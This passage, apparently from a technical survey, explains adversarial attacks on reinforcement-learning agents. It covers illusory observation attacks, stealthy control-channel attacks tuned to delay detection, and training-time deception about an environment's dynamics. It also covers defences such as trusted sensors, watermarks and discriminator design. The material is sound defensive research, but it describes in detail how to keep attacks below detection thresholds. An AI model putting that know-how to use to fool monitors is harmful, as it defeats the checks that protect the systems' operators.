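With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, Φ has to exceed 0.38. If an open valve is worth 5 points more than a closed one, and the attacker thinks it opens 80% of the time when the true rate is 90%, the expected value is off by 0.5, which exceeds 0.38. If the attacker's estimate is 85%, the error is 0.25 and the guarantee fails.

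The agent must therefore know the environment better than the attacker does. The paper proves that the agent's required learning time grows in proportion to the attacker's. If the attacker's probabilities are exact, Φ is zero, which agrees with the result for perfect illusory attacks.

This condition is demanding because Φ is the smallest effect across all states and actions. If the attacker's estimate is exactly right for just one state and action, the guarantee no longer holds, although the detector may still find errors elsewhere. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of an indefinitely long attack, so it doesn't bound how long detection takes.

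An agent can also keep an advantage over the attacker by acting unpredictably. Rani and Franceschetti describe earlier defences that add a secret random signal, called a watermark, to the agent's commands. If an attacker replays old recordings, the readings won't respond to the watermark. But an attacker who can see each command and calculate its effect can produce the right response, so a watermark is much less useful against the attacks on CartPole described above.

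### Trading damage against detection in control systems

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) applies the same approach to attacks on actions. In this setting, the agent reads the true state, but the attacker replaces the agent's command before it reaches the machine, and the agent can't see the replacement.

Limiting the size of a change doesn't make it hard to detect, so the information rate I is used to measure detectability. I is the average KL divergence per step between the next states during the attack and those the agent's own command would have produced. It replaces D in the formula for CUSUM's delay, log T / D. With T = 10,000 steps and I = 0.21, the average delay in the worst case is about 44 steps.

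In a simulated warehouse, the agent ordered stock to meet uncertain demand. One attack could change each order by at most three units, and a second was limited to an information rate of at most 0.21. Both reduced the agent's performance by a similar amount, but the second took roughly three times as long to detect.

That attack was random. Replacing an order the same way every time shifts the results consistently, but a random mixture of replacements can spread the effect over outcomes that also occur without an attack. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Russo and Proutiere prove that the best Gaussian attack balances damage and stealth better than the best fixed one.

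Defenders could also use Russo and Proutiere's method to estimate how low an attacker could keep the information rate for any level of performance loss, and then compare policies by how hard they are to damage without detection. They left attacks on observations to future work.

### False dynamics during training

An illusory attack hides that it is taking place. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) study attacks that can succeed even when the agent knows about them, because the attacks hide the environment's true dynamics during training.

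If an attacker always swapped the effects of "left" and "right", an agent that knew this could swap them back. So the attacker decides at random, before training begins, which dynamics the agent will see. In one of the paper's examples, a country sends small drones to find out whether its opponent has a strong air defence, which has a prior probability of 50%. The opponent tosses a coin to decide whether to show an air defence during the test, regardless of what it has, so the country learns nothing from the test.

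Let X be the true dynamics and Y the dynamics the agent sees. The attacker tries to minimise their mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much Y reveals about X, while keeping the average cost of the deception within a set limit. This is a rate-distortion problem in information theory.

The proof that the agent must lose reward has two steps. First, suppose each possible X has a different best policy, and any other policy loses more than some amount c. If the agent's best guess about X is wrong with probability E, its expected loss is at least cE. Second, an inequality from information theory, Fano's, gives a lower limit on E:

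E ≥ (H(X) − I(X; Y) − 1) / log₂(number of possible dynamics)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X before training, in bits. With six equally likely possibilities, H(X) is 2.58. If Y reveals nothing about X, E is therefore at least 1.58 / 2.58, or 61%. E is actually 83% in this case, because the agent can only guess one of the six.

In a simulated environment with three states and two equally likely dynamics, the attack made the agent lose about 44% of the best possible return. The attacker can achieve the same effect by changing only the observations, using one random relabelling of the states throughout training.

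The coin toss, like the attack on states A and B, keeps the proportions unchanged. Each of the two dynamics appears in half of all training runs, with or without the attacker, so neither looks suspicious. A discriminator trained on these recordings would learn the false dynamics as normal and could later flag true observations.

The bound assumes that the agent doesn't revise its policy when it meets the real environment after training. An agent that kept learning from true observations could discover the deception. Lu and colleagues contrast their attack with illusory attacks, which take place during operation.

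### What a trusted sensor restores

Most robots have several sensors, and an attacker may not control all of them. In an example from Franzmeyer and colleagues, an attacker can reach a rescue robot's cameras but not its internal accelerometers. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) similarly assumes that an attacker can alter a mobile robot's camera images but not other readings, such as those from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light.

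The impossibility result then applies only to the altered channel by itself. A trusted sensor responds to the real environment, so its readings soon stop matching the false ones. In the example with states A and B, suppose a trusted sensor is correct 80% of the time. Without an attack, it agrees with the main report in 80% of episodes. Under the undetectable attack, two thirds of the main reports are false, and agreement falls to 40%. A detector that flags an attack when they agree in five or fewer of ten episodes would catch 83% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 3%.

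An attacker who can read the trusted sensor but not alter it can choose false reports that keep the agreement at 80%. The attacker has much less freedom, though, because the proportions of A and B now have to be right separately for each reading of the trusted sensor. The table shows how much reward the agent still gets under the most harmful undetectable attack, even if it bases its actions only on the main report.

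| Accuracy of the trusted sensor | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1 |

Even an inaccurate trusted sensor therefore limits the damage, if it measures something relevant. In a CartPole test, Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the agent correct readings of either the pole or the cart and let the attacker alter the rest. Agents trained against an attacker scored 182 out of 500 with correct pole readings, but only 16 with correct cart readings. Agents without this training scored about 10 in both cases, so they didn't use the trusted readings. The test measured the agents' returns, not whether a detector noticed the attack.

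A second sensor also helps little if the same attack reaches it. Researchers have built attacks on systems that combine cameras and LiDAR. A hardened channel, which the attacker cannot alter, needs its own protection, such as separate wiring.

The trusted sensor supplies the state s in a discriminator's tuple (s, o, a, o'). During the CartPole attack, s would show a falling pole while the false readings show an upright one.

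The developer also has to choose suitable negatives, or the discriminator may ignore s. In clean tuples, o and s agree, so either one is enough to predict o'. If the negatives differ from clean tuples only in a shuffled o', the network can learn to compare o' with o alone. It would then accept an illusory attack, in which o and o' match each other but not s. To prevent this, the developer should include some negatives in which o' follows from o but both contradict s.

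An agent can also look for trusted evidence on its own. In another grid world, an attacker shifted two landmarks that the agent used to find its goal, but could not move the walls. The agent could have noticed that the landmarks' distances from the walls had changed, and then used the walls to find its way. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* concludes that agents must seek such "realism feedback" to withstand illusory attacks.
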